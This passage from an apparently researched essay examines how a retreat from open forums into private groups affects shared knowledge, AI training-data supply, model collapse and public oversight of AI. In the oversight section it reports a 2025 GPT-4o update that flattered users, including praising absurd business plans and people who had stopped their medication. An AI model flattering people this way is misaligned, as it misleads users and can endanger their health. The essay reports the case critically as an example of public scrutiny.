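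Granovetter also surveyed 282 American men about how they had found their jobs, and according to Stanford News (2023), casual contacts had helped more than close ones. LinkedIn later ran an experiment that randomly varied the contacts it suggested to more than 20 million people. In the results, reported in *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (2022), weaker ties led to more job changes, but only up to a point, and strong ties worked better in less digital industries. Finding a job is not quite the same as gaining knowledge, but both studies suggest that people often get useful news from those they hardly know.

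Strangers can find an open forum's answers through search engines without having even weak ties to its members. An answer in a group chat reaches another group only when someone who belongs to both notices that it is needed there and takes the trouble to repeat it.

### False claims in private groups

False claims can go largely unchallenged in private messaging groups, where outsiders can't see them. For *Deciphering Viral Trends in WhatsApp* (2024), Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues collected messages that 180 people in India, Indonesia and Colombia donated from their private groups. The team examined 1,391 that WhatsApp had labeled "forwarded many times". Misinformation made up more than 25 percent of the Indian messages, 30 percent of the Indonesian ones and 10 percent of the Colombian ones. The annotators also read the messages around each one and found only a handful of cases in which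 a member challenged a false claim. Some false claims kept circulating after fact-checkers had publicly refuted them.

These percentages describe viral messages, which are a small part of what people write in private groups. The participants weren't typical of their countries, and the Indian ones were all Hindu men from one village. The study also didn't compare private groups with an open forum.

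In *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, Liu, Rahimian and Garimella used a much larger collection of 5.1 million messages from almost 6,000 groups in northern India. They estimated that misinformation, hate speech and propaganda spread further from group to group than other messages. But they cite research finding that false news spread further than true news on Twitter too, so privacy is not the whole explanation. On an open platform, though, a stranger can reply under a false post. WhatsApp encrypts its messages, so even the company can't read them.

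Forwarded messages traveled easily between these groups, but corrections apparently did not. A model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor, described in Zollman's review, may help explain why. In the model, people pass on a correction only if they have already heard the false claim, so the correction always reaches fewer people than the claim does. Pooling verdicts made the nine enclaves more accurate because each passed on its conclusion whether or not it was exciting, while people who forward messages are much choosier about what they share.

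Politeness can also keep people from correcting false claims. For *What explains the spread of misinformation in online personal messaging networks?*, Chadwick, Vaccari and Hall interviewed 102 people in Britain. They say in a Loughborough University summary that people in small groups of family, friends and colleagues tend to trust one another and avoid conflict, so false claims about vaccines are more likely to go unchallenged.

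Misinformation may be a bigger problem in groups of strangers. Using two national surveys in Brazil, Kalogeropoulos and Rossini found that people in WhatsApp groups where they had no personal ties saw and believed more misinformation (*Unraveling WhatsApp group dynamics to understand the threat of misinformation*, 2025). This is a correlation, and people who already believe such claims may be more likely to join these groups. But members of some groups set rules to keep misinformation out of their chats, as Chadwick describes in *New Study*.

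An enclave of engineers who enjoy correcting one another would probably keep its members much better informed than a family chat would. People on open technical forums already correct one another bluntly, and a group that moved together might keep that habit, though it would be harder to maintain once the members became friends.

### Who would be left out

The LinkedIn experiments lend some support to Erin Kissane's objection that retreat suits people who already have a strong network. People who gained more acquaintances of the useful kind changed jobs more often, which suggests that newcomers to a trade, who have few acquaintances, would be at a disadvantage.

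Speakers of small languages would lose in two ways. A language may have only 200 people who write about beekeeping, and if they split into ten private groups, each group has little experience to draw on and a beginner can't find any of them. Machine translation now lets those beginners use open forums in English or German, which makes up for much of what they can't find in their own language, but they would lose that option too if those forums became private.

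Some people would gain, however. A patient with a stigmatized illness or an employee with a dangerous boss may tell a private group things they would never post in public, so sharing them in an enclave takes nothing from the public record.

### Closed circles that published

Small closed circles have served public knowledge well in the past, mainly because they published. Scholars in the 17th century exchanged results by letter, and a stranger usually needed an introduction to take part. Marin Mersenne, a friar in Paris, passed news from one correspondent to another. In 1665 Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society in London, began printing extracts from such letters in the *Philosophical Transactions*. The Society elected its own members, but anyone who could afford the journal could read it. Many professional bodies later did much the same, setting exams for members and selling their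 journals to outsiders.

By contrast, the Chamberlens, a family who attended births in London, invented an obstetric forceps and kept the design secret for more than a century, so other practitioners had to manage without it.

Scholars had a good reason to publish because they got credit for being first. A repairer in a group chat gets thanks from the group and gains little by writing the answer up again for strangers. Publishing also takes some skill. *Testimonial Norms*, which models scientists who sometimes misunderstand one another, finds that insular communities make discoveries faster but pass them on less accurately. An enclave that wants to be useful to outsiders probably needs somebody like Oldenburg who will do the dull work of writing things up.

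### Could chatbots carry knowledge between groups?

A chatbot could take over much of that dull work. A group could let one read its discussions and either publish what the members had worked out, without their names, or answer questions from other groups. The members would have to agree, and people who joined an enclave to get away from AI might well refuse.

Chatbots could also undo the benefit of having separate groups. If nine enclaves all adopt the same chatbot's answer, their nine verdicts count as only one. That is fine if the chatbot is right 99 percent of the time on that kind of question. If it is right 80 percent of the time, the enclaves would have done better by judging for themselves and pooling their verdicts, which gave the right answer 95 percent of the time.

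Network research supports this caution. In the models Zollman reviews, groups tend to judge worse when a few members have most of the influence, unless those members are also the most reliable. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) similarly reports that concentrated influence helps or harms groups of AI agents depending on how competent the influential agents are. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents that wrote research proposals together agreed too early when they communicated a lot. Isolated subgroups produced more varied ideas, with only modest differences in quality.

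A chatbot that carries claims between groups can also make one report look like many. If it passes one group's claim to eight others, and members of those groups repeat it, a reader may count nine confirmations. Tanasoca, in *Against Bot Democracy*, calls this mistake epistemic double-counting and argues that a person deciding what to believe is more vulnerable to it than a voting procedure is. A chatbot that carried knowledge well would say how many groups had reached a conclusion separately and what each had tried. It could still pass on only what somebody had told it, so it couldn't warn people that a fix fails on newer machines if nobody had reported the failure.

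### Which knowledge would suffer most

If a large share of discussion moved into enclaves that published little, some kinds of knowledge would be barely affected. Mathematical proofs, the syntax of programming languages and the contents of manuals are already published, and chatbots explain them well. People can also check much of this themselves by running the code or following the proof, so it matters little how many others agree. Academic research would be fairly safe as long as researchers' careers depend on publishing it.

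Practical advice about common problems would suffer somewhat more, mainly because it would go out of date. Most enclaves of repairers would include someone who knew the usual faults of a popular dishwasher, but outsiders would have only old public answers that nobody corrected. On health and politics, members of closed groups would probably see more unchallenged false claims, since such claims already spread easily between private chats.

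People would lose the most knowledge that is rare, recent or local and comes from personal experience. For example, if a drug causes an odd symptom in one patient in 500, a private group of 50 patients has about a 10 percent chance of including anyone with the symptom, and that person would probably think it was a coincidence. An open forum with 5,000 patients would have about ten such people, and one of them might search for the symptom and find the others.

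## How much would closing reduce the human-written text for training, and would models suffer?

Even if nobody published anything new for the next five years, AI developers would run out of public human text only about half a year sooner. They already have an enormous amount of it, and their use is growing so fast that a smaller supply hardly changes the date. Models would suffer more from losing recent, rare and first-hand knowledge, such as one patient's account of a drug's odd side effect. That knowledge makes up so little of the text that losing it would barely change the total.

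### How much public text there is

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. A token is a word or part of a word, and 100 tokens are about 80 English words. The standard estimate of how much text exists comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published it in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and revised it in 2024.

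One estimate of the text on the indexed web, the pages that search engines list, starts with Google's index, put at 250 billion pages. With an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in all of these numbers gives a middle estimate of 510 trillion, with a range from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the open archive of web pages, has about 130 trillion tokens, and the whole web, including text that search engines can't reach, has about 3,100 trillion.

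By these estimates, search engines already couldn't index about five-sixths of online text in 2024. People uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens that year, while the indexed web probably grew by no more than 10 percent, or about 51 trillion tokens. Most new writing therefore seems to have gone to places strangers can't search, and much of it would have gone there without AI.

Much of the indexed web is junk, and Villalobos and colleagues think 10 to 40 percent of it is good enough to train on. They also estimate that training on the same text several times can multiply the effective stock by up to five. If a quarter of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens is usable and repetition makes it worth 2.4 times as much, the effective stock is 306 trillion. Epoch AI's own estimate is about 300 trillion, with a 90 percent range from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

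Up to 2024, training datasets grew about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest had reached about 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest would match the 300 trillion token stock in just under four years, so developers would use it up in about 2028. Epoch AI's 80 percent range is 2026 to 2032. The date also depends on how much text developers use for a model of a given size. Many train fairly small models on far more text than is ideal for their size, because small models cost less to run. If developers use five times the ideal amount, the stock lasts until 2027, and if they use a hundred times, it would have run out in 2025.

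Language datasets are growing 3.7-fold a year, according to a later Epoch AI page. Its table, which runs to August 2025, lists 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3, 30 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 and 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for a smaller model released the same day as gpt-oss-120b. The 150 trillion figure may be an estimate from computing power, in which case it would count repeated readings of the same text. If datasets grew 3.7-fold a year from Qwen3's 36 trillion in April 2025, they would reach 300 trillion in December 2026. The biggest developers may therefore be reaching the limit about now, but they rarely publish the figures that would confirm it.

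The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a much lower number, about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text online, and says models already train on nearly that much. This matches Epoch AI's 2022 estimate, which Epoch AI raised after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better for training than collections of books and papers. Qwen3's dataset alone is more than three times the 2022 estimate.

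### What closing would take away

Suppose that a share s of the stock is left after closing, and that datasets grow g-fold a year. Developers then run out earlier by

ln(1/s) / ln(g) years.

If the indexed web would otherwise grow by 10 percent a year, five years without any new public writing would leave the stock at 62 percent of what it would have been (1/1.1^5). With training datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, the stock would run out about six and a half months earlier.

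| What disappears | Stock left | Earlier, if datasets grow 2.4-fold a year | Earlier, if datasets grow 3.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on Reddit | 99.8% | Less than a day | Less than a day |
| All new public writing for five years | 62% | 6.5 months | 4.4 months |
| Half of the existing stock | 50% | 9.5 months | 6.4 months |
| Nine-tenths of the existing stock | 10% | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |

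The first row assumes that Reddit has 27 billion posts and comments averaging 40 tokens each. That is 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 0.2 percent of the indexed web. Even if all of Reddit but only a quarter of the rest of the indexed web were good enough for training, Reddit would make up less than 1 percent of the usable text.

Losing half of the existing stock is unlikely, because it has been widely copied. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), Common Crawl has over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion every month. Developers who downloaded those pages keep them even if the original sites close. Copyright law is a bigger threat to old text than closing is. The same paper describes how the Pile, a popular training dataset, went offline after criticism that it included copyrighted books. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) collects public domain and openly licensed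 text, which rights holders can't easily withdraw. The collection is 8 terabytes, or roughly 2 trillion tokens, under a tenth of what Qwen3 used.

Once developers are training on all the available text, a smaller stock also means less text for every later model. Epoch AI uses a rule of thumb that a model should have about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, a number adjusted during training. By that rule, half as much text suits a model half the size, which takes a quarter of the computing power to train. Developers with more computing power could still train larger models on the same text. Epoch AI thinks this could be worth up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before the gains level off.

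### Small amounts of valuable text

A thread about a dishwasher fault might have 500 tokens, about a trillionth of the indexed web. If the repairer explains the fault in a group chat instead, no estimate of the stock of human-written text will change. But if the thread would have been the only public account of that fault, a model trained later will have nothing to learn the answer from.

willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, argues that where today's models do badly, the reason is almost always that the web covers the subject thinly or the data are private. He adds that even a model that learned far more from each page couldn't learn what nobody wrote down. He mostly means the inner workings of companies and professions, and his "almost always" is an impression rather than a count. But his argument applies just as well to what hobbyists and patients know.

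Forums also help developers choose which other web pages to train on. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes OpenWebText, a 2019 dataset of only about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained mostly on text chosen this way. Developers now train software to pick good pages, so they depend less on votes. That software can recognize a clear explanation, but it can't determine whether a repair worked for the people who tried it.

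Web search makes up for some of what models miss in training. A chatbot with web search can find a thread posted yesterday, and many sites that refuse training crawlers allow search crawlers. Refusing training crawlers therefore does fairly little harm to a chatbot's recent knowledge as long as the pages stay open to readers, but posts in a private group are unavailable for both training and search.

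### Which sites refuse AI crawlers

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, measured how much training text comes from sites that refuse AI crawlers. For 14,000 web domains behind three open training datasets, they used the Wayback Machine to recover old versions of robots.txt, the file that lists a site's unwanted crawlers. They counted a site's text as restricted if the file completely refused at least one of several organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl.

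The restricted share of text in the three datasets rose from about 1 percent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 percent by April 2024. Among the domains that supplied the most text, it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year. News sites, forums and social media led the increase. On the largest news sites, the restricted share rose from 3 percent to nearly 45 percent.

These figures overstate what any one developer lost. In the most important part of one dataset, sites refused OpenAI's crawlers for 25.9 percent of the text, but Anthropic's for 13.3 percent, Google's AI crawler for 9.8 percent and Meta's for 4.1 percent. By the earlier formula, losing 7 percent brings exhaustion forward by about a month, and losing 33 percent by five and a half months.

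Restrictions have since spread, though most sites still have none. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites in September 2025. About a tenth of the sites completely disallowed OpenAI's training crawler, as did a quarter of the top thousand. These are shares of sites, so they can't show whether the share of text that is restricted has grown since *Consent in Crisis*.

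Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, looked at 569 websites of young software companies in October 2026. Only 18 blocked any training crawler, and three blocked an AI search crawler. Mehri and colleagues have a commercial interest in the subject because they run a business that measures how visible companies are in AI answers, but the result is unsurprising, since start-ups want chatbots to mention them.

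The text that stays available is therefore a biased sample. Longpre and colleagues expected it to shift from news and forums toward companies and online shops. AI-written text is also most common on commercial pages, so refusals could raise its share of training data even if the amount of AI text online stayed the same.

Refusals may also bias training text against factual news outlets. Among 3,668 news outlets, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55 percent of those rated highly factual refused OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 4 percent of those rated low. In FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl, the share of text from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46 percent in the 2020 release to 0.26 percent in the 2025 release. Comparing two releases can't establish that refusals caused the fall, and the share was already very small in 2020.

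The same study found no decline in educational text. About 9.7 percent of FineWeb has counted as educational since 2022, up from 8.3 percent before. But a language model graded the text, and AI-written pages often read like textbooks, so some of the increase could be AI text. The study also found that over a fifth of the educational text collected before 2024 came from domains that had since closed those pages to Common Crawl. Developers still have the old copies but would miss future additions from those sites.

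### Do crawlers obey?

The best-known developers mostly follow robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages a site doesn't want them to visit. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied with it. Mehri and colleagues cite a controlled test in which compliance varied between types of crawler and fell as the instructions became stricter. Terms of service have less effect. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms covering about half of the text they studied limit how data can be used, but say most crawlers ignore them.

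Developers also have a legal way around a site's refusal. A site may refuse training crawlers but admit those that fetch a page for a chatbot's user. If the developer trains on users' conversations, the page can end up in the training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point this out but don't measure how much text is collected this way.

So a refusal works best against developers who follow the rules. A repair forum that wants to keep its answers out of every model has to close itself to public readers as well.

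### Training on AI-written text

As human text runs short, developers could train on text from other models, whether they collect it from the web or generate it on purpose. This could lead to model collapse, in which models lose quality and variety as they are repeatedly trained on earlier models' output. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) compares the effect to a person in an echo chamber who keeps repeating mistakes and forgets whatever rarely comes up.

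When models train on earlier models' output, rare facts disappear first, and chance alone can explain why. Suppose one repair post in 1,000 mentions a certain fault, and a model learns that rate exactly and writes 1,000 new posts. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the fault, which would leave it out of the next model's training data. If each new model learns only from 1,000 posts by the one before, there is a 73 percent chance that the fault will have disappeared from the posts after five rounds. A fault mentioned in one post out of ten would almost certainly survive.

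In the best-known experiment, from 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of small language models, each on the output of the one before. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. When they kept a tenth of the original human text in each round, the models' performance declined much less.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that real developers don't throw out their old data. In the simplest mathematical version, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, replacing the data every round makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so after ten rounds it is ten times as large as at the start. If each round's data are added to the earlier data instead, the error is about 1.55 times as large after ten rounds and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its starting size. In the repair example,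 the fault can't disappear as long as the original 1,000 posts stay in the collection.

In less reassuring theoretical work, Dohmatob and colleagues showed that if a fixed share of the data is AI-written, even a small one, a model can stop improving as its dataset grows. Developers can reduce the problem by filtering out bad AI text or giving it less weight. But nobody outside the leading companies knows exactly what their training mixtures contain, so it is hard to say how closely any of these theoretical models matches them.

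The reply to the collapse argument seems convincing for knowledge from before 2022, because the human text exists and developers have kept it. It doesn't work for things that happen later. If a new dishwasher comes out in 2028 and its owners discuss it only in private groups, developers have no human text about it to keep. A model might still write a fluent answer based on older machines, and once people post such answers publicly, the answers become training text for the next model.

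### Text that developers make themselves

Synthetic data, which developers generate on purpose, is safest where software can check the result, for example by running a program's tests or verifying a formal proof. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sees a risk of model collapse where answers are hard to verify, such as in creative writing, strategic planning and generating scientific hypotheses. Repair advice falls somewhere in between, because it is easy to verify for someone who has the machine but not for a model.

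Another approach is to rewrite human text that developers would otherwise discard. *RePro* (2025) trains a model to rewrite low-quality web pages and rewards it for good writing and faithfulness to the original. This can increase the usable share of the web while adding little invented content. If filters currently accept a quarter of the indexed web and rewriting makes another quarter usable, the usable stock doubles, which would offset the loss of half the web. However, rewriting can't recover information that the original page didn't contain.

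Better selection has already made a large difference. Patel and Han trained small models using different combinations of the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Models trained on the 2025 dataset needed a twelfth of the computing power to do as well as those trained on the 2019 dataset. Better model designs cut the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7. The newer datasets were also larger, so filtering can't explain all of the gain, and Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for big models. They don't know whether synthetic data can get developers past the limit of human text, and they warn that sorting a fixed collection can bring only limited gains.

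### Pretraining sped up in 2026

Pretraining has sped up at OpenAI, though it should be slowing down if a shortage of text were holding the leading developers back. In November 2026, the company's chief scientist published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* how to calculate a model's loss. You take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then average the results. A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 90 percent gives 0.11, so a lower loss is better.

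In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed these figures, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. In relative terms, the probability that a model gives to the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year on average at the older rate and rises by 17 percent at the newer one.

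A rough calculation suggests that the amount of text matters little by comparison. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training text. At 300 trillion tokens, the law's term for limited text adds about 0.036 to the loss, and halving the text adds about 0.008 more. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI makes that much progress in less than three weeks. The law was derived from much smaller models trained on general web text, so this comparison is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

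This is strong evidence against a general halt in pretraining, but weaker evidence about the knowledge people share on forums. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and a model can get much better at predicting code without learning anything new about dishwashers or drug side effects. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also notes that the test set was small, that OpenAI's early models did not all split text into tokens the same way, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artifact of the measurement. But Kaplan has since published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and it also falls.

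OpenAI's loss hardly changed for almost three years before 2026, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. A shortage of text could explain that, but other explanations fit better. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes it to a shortage of chips and to cheaper ways of improving models being discovered. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), thinks in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Both would explain the speed-up that followed without any new supply of human text. If gw is right, the fast pace may not last, and a limit on text could still become visible once OpenAI has caught up.

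Models can also improve a great deal after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success. Such training depends more on tasks with checkable answers than on new web pages. Conversely, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish site Techkoll, reports a sudden change in OpenAI's loss with no matching sudden change in two broader measures of capability.

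### Closed to the public but open to AI

A login wall keeps strangers out, but the company that runs the site can still read everything and sell it, as Reddit already does. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti list six newspapers that have chosen OpenAI as a customer, including the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*. Their robots.txt files admit OpenAI's crawlers but refuse those of its rivals. A university researcher who follows the same files can't crawl the sites at all.

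Some platform owners train models themselves. Meta uses public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and the company behind the chatbot Grok uses posts from X, so neither has to buy those posts. Private groups are harder to use, at least on WhatsApp and Signal, where encryption prevents the companies from reading messages. Discord can read what people write on its servers, so its members depend on its policies to keep their discussions out of training data.

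Epoch AI left private messages out of its estimate because using them would raise legal problems and because they are spread over several competing platforms. Both reasons still apply, but the temptation to use them will grow. Epoch AI's figures put five times as much text outside the indexed web as inside it.

Conversations with chatbots may be a more important source. OpenAI and several other developers train on many consumers' chats unless the user opts out. If a billion people each typed 200 tokens a day, or about 160 words, they would produce 73 trillion tokens a year, more than the indexed web gains even at the top of Epoch AI's range. Much of it would be repetitive and of little use for training, but people also tell chatbots what happened when they followed their advice. Somebody who writes "I tried that and it still stops halfway" is reporting what a forum member would once have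 posted as a correction. From a thousand such messages, the developer can learn that the fix fails on newer machines, but repairers and rival developers can't search them.

Developers also pay people to write training text. willdepue estimates that they spend roughly $7 billion a year on data from outside suppliers. Reddit's contracts bring in about $67 million a year, around 1 percent of that. willdepue expects the spending to exceed $100 billion by 2030. That forecast is one commentator's extrapolation, but current spending already makes a general shortage less likely. A developer can hire accountants and doctors to fill a known gap, but it is much harder to buy an observation that nobody knew to ask for, such as an unexpected symptom.

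Closing therefore favors companies with money, many users or a platform of their own. It most harms universities, small developers and nonprofits that rely on Common Crawl, whose crawler many sites refuse. In the *Consent in Crisis* data, sites refused that crawler access to 13.3 percent of the most important text, the same share as for Anthropic's crawler, even though Common Crawl gives its archive away. willdepue expects models from different companies to become less alike as each trains on its own private data. One reader replied that companies with valuable data will realize what it is worth and refuse to hand it over, and that some publishers already regret their early deals with OpenAI.

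### What to expect by 2030

If all public writing stopped today, the stock of public text at the end of 2030 would be about 32 percent below its trend, even if it would otherwise have grown by 10 percent a year. The shortfall would exceed a third only if developers also lost access to old text, probably through court rulings, and the chance of that is perhaps 5 percent. Closing is about as unlikely to noticeably slow progress in the best general-purpose models by 2030, since developers can buy data, generate it or collect it from their users.

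Gaps in practical knowledge are much more likely. There is perhaps a 40 percent chance that the best models of 2030, with web search turned off, will give less accurate answers about everyday products and problems from the previous two years than the models of 2024 gave about those of their time. With search turned on, the chance is closer to 20 percent, because enough people will probably still post on sites that search engines can reach. Researchers could test this by asking models about the faults of appliances released at different dates and checking the answers with repairers.

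Closing would most likely change who has the text. There is about an 80 percent chance that by 2030 the largest developers will train on substantially more human writing from licensed archives and users' chats that outsiders can't get than they do now. A model's answers might then reflect that a dishwasher fix no longer works, even if no public page mentions it.

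## What would closing do to public oversight of AI?

If open forums closed, people outside AI companies would probably learn about AI failures later. But AI-written text has so far harmed public oversight less than the secrecy that companies and governments have chosen.

Outsiders learn what AI systems do mainly from users' public complaints, research on platform data, audits of training text, archived web pages, and public consultations. Some of these channels depend on open forums much more than others.

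### Complaints that anyone can read

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted screenshots on X and Reddit of it praising absurd business plans and congratulating people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It later admitted that before the release its tests had looked good, but some expert testers had found the model's behavior slightly off.

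When OpenAI's chatbot began praising people too much, a user couldn't tell from one conversation that the model had changed. The change became obvious once thousands of strangers could compare screenshots. If they had posted only in private groups, each group would have seen a few odd replies, and journalists might have seen none. OpenAI could still have found the problem in its own records, but it would have been under less pressure to explain it.

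Incident databases indirectly depend on open forums. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, collects cases of harm mostly from news articles, and reporters often find stories in public posts. A failure that people discuss only on a Discord server won't reach the database unless a member tells someone outside.

AI-written text could damage this channel, because a convincing story about a chatbot's bad advice takes seconds to invent. Too many invented stories would force a database's editors to spend most of their checking time on junk, as curl's maintainers did. But many false reports about chatbots are easier to expose than a false claim about a dishwasher, because anyone can try the same prompt and see whether the chatbot fails again.

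Public complaints can only cover models that the public can use, so open forums reveal nothing about a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

### Data for outside researchers

Individual users can't see some problems. A person who reads one comment from a fake account can't tell that 500 similar accounts exist. Researchers find such networks by collecting posts in bulk, usually through a platform's API.

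According to *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), a "golden age" of such access began around 2010, when many platforms offered it voluntarily. Facebook sharply cut access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of users' data. Twitter ended free access in 2023. Reddit then restricted its API and cut off Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts that many researchers relied on. Reddit later let moderators use Pushshift. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking which posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram.

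*Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) describes how Twitter restricted access to its data. Previously, anyone could collect two million recent tweets a month for free, and research institutions could search the entire archive. The new basic plan offered 15,000 tweets a month for $200. At that rate, collecting two million tweets would take 11 years and cost about $26,700. The audit team lost its access while still collecting data.

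Nobody has a full count of the studies lost. In a 2023 survey that the Coalition for Independent Technology Research ran for Reuters, researchers reported canceling, suspending or changing more than 100 studies of X. That figure doesn't include studies that researchers never started.

The loss matters for AI because researchers need recent posts to measure how many are machine-written. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that nobody can reliably test a Twitter bot detector without up-to-date data. Researchers can still use old datasets, but many predate the models that now write posts.

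Platforms offer researchers some official access to data, but they decide what to leave out. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared what users see with what researchers can retrieve. Meta's system leaves out accounts with too few followers, and TikTok's leaves out posts by people under 18. Posts deleted by a platform are also missing, so someone investigating a network of fake accounts after its removal may find nothing to study.

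Outsiders also have trouble checking whether the official data are complete. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes a dataset that lacked nearly half of the relevant users, a gap researchers discovered only after several papers had used the data. Outsiders can copy public pages without the platform's help and compare them with the official data, but a login wall makes that harder. Researchers who manage it may still hesitate to publish, for fear of losing their official access.

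### What a model has read

In 2021 Dodge and colleagues audited C4, a public dataset that Google had made from Common Crawl to train language models. Google had discarded every page containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. The audit found that this filter removed 42 percent of the documents most likely in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6 percent of those in white-aligned English.

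Without the dataset, outsiders might have noticed that a model handled these dialects badly, but they would have had to guess why. Public datasets also allowed researchers to study how many sites refuse AI crawlers and how much news from factual outlets remains in training text.

Nobody outside the companies can run such an audit on Reddit's licensed archive or on users' chats with a chatbot. Lawsuits occasionally reveal what data a company has collected. In a copyright case against Anthropic, a federal judge's 2025 ruling disclosed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. But a lawsuit requires a plaintiff with money and a legal claim, and it reveals only information relevant to the case.

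Closing would make such audits only a little harder, because the leading developers already keep their training mixtures secret, including the parts from the open web.

### Old versions of web pages

In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies. Reporters noticed within days and could quote the old wording. Without a copy of the old page, readers would have had only the company's account of what had changed.

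Archived pages can also show when officials changed something. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) used the Wayback Machine to study the US government's website for comments on proposed rules. They had shown in July that anyone who attached a file to a comment could claim the comment represented up to 999,999 people, and the site would add that number to its public count. Their test raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants, but the true number was about 164,000.

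In October, Marcum and Haddad noticed that the problem was gone. The Wayback Machine had saved versions of the site's code, which showed that the agency in charge had removed the question on September 4 and relabeled the count six days later. They gave the officials credit for the fix.

When news sites block the Internet Archive, they put news coverage at risk of being lost from the public record, such as what an AI executive once told a local paper. Most of AI companies' own policy pages can still be archived, but some announcements never appear on an ordinary web page. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, has long posted news for its users on a Discord server, where the Wayback Machine can't save it.

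### Comments to government agencies

Public consultations show what AI companies want from governments. In 2025 the White House asked for views on its AI Action Plan and published more than 10,000 responses. Anyone could read OpenAI's request that the government protect developers' right to train on copyrighted material.

AI-written comments can spoil a public consultation, as the student Max Weiss showed in 2019. He used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program and submitted them to a federal website. They made up 55 percent of the 1,810 comments received. People who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency, which removed his comments.

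A more recent case is widely cited but much less clear. In June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles region voted 7–5 against fees on new gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" lobbying platform. GovTech republished the story under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

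The headline goes further than the evidence. CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign, according to Takemura in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. There is better evidence that some people never agreed to the comments sent in their names. The regulator's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies, three of them from people who knew nothing about the comments. Five replies are far too few to estimate what share of the 20,000 comments were fake, but other details were suspicious. For example, one comment thanked the agency's director for opposing a rule his own agency had written.

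The comments also may not have decided the vote. Insiders thought the comments had almost certainly influenced it, but nearly 40 local governments had opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate the campaign, CleanTechnica reported in *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*.

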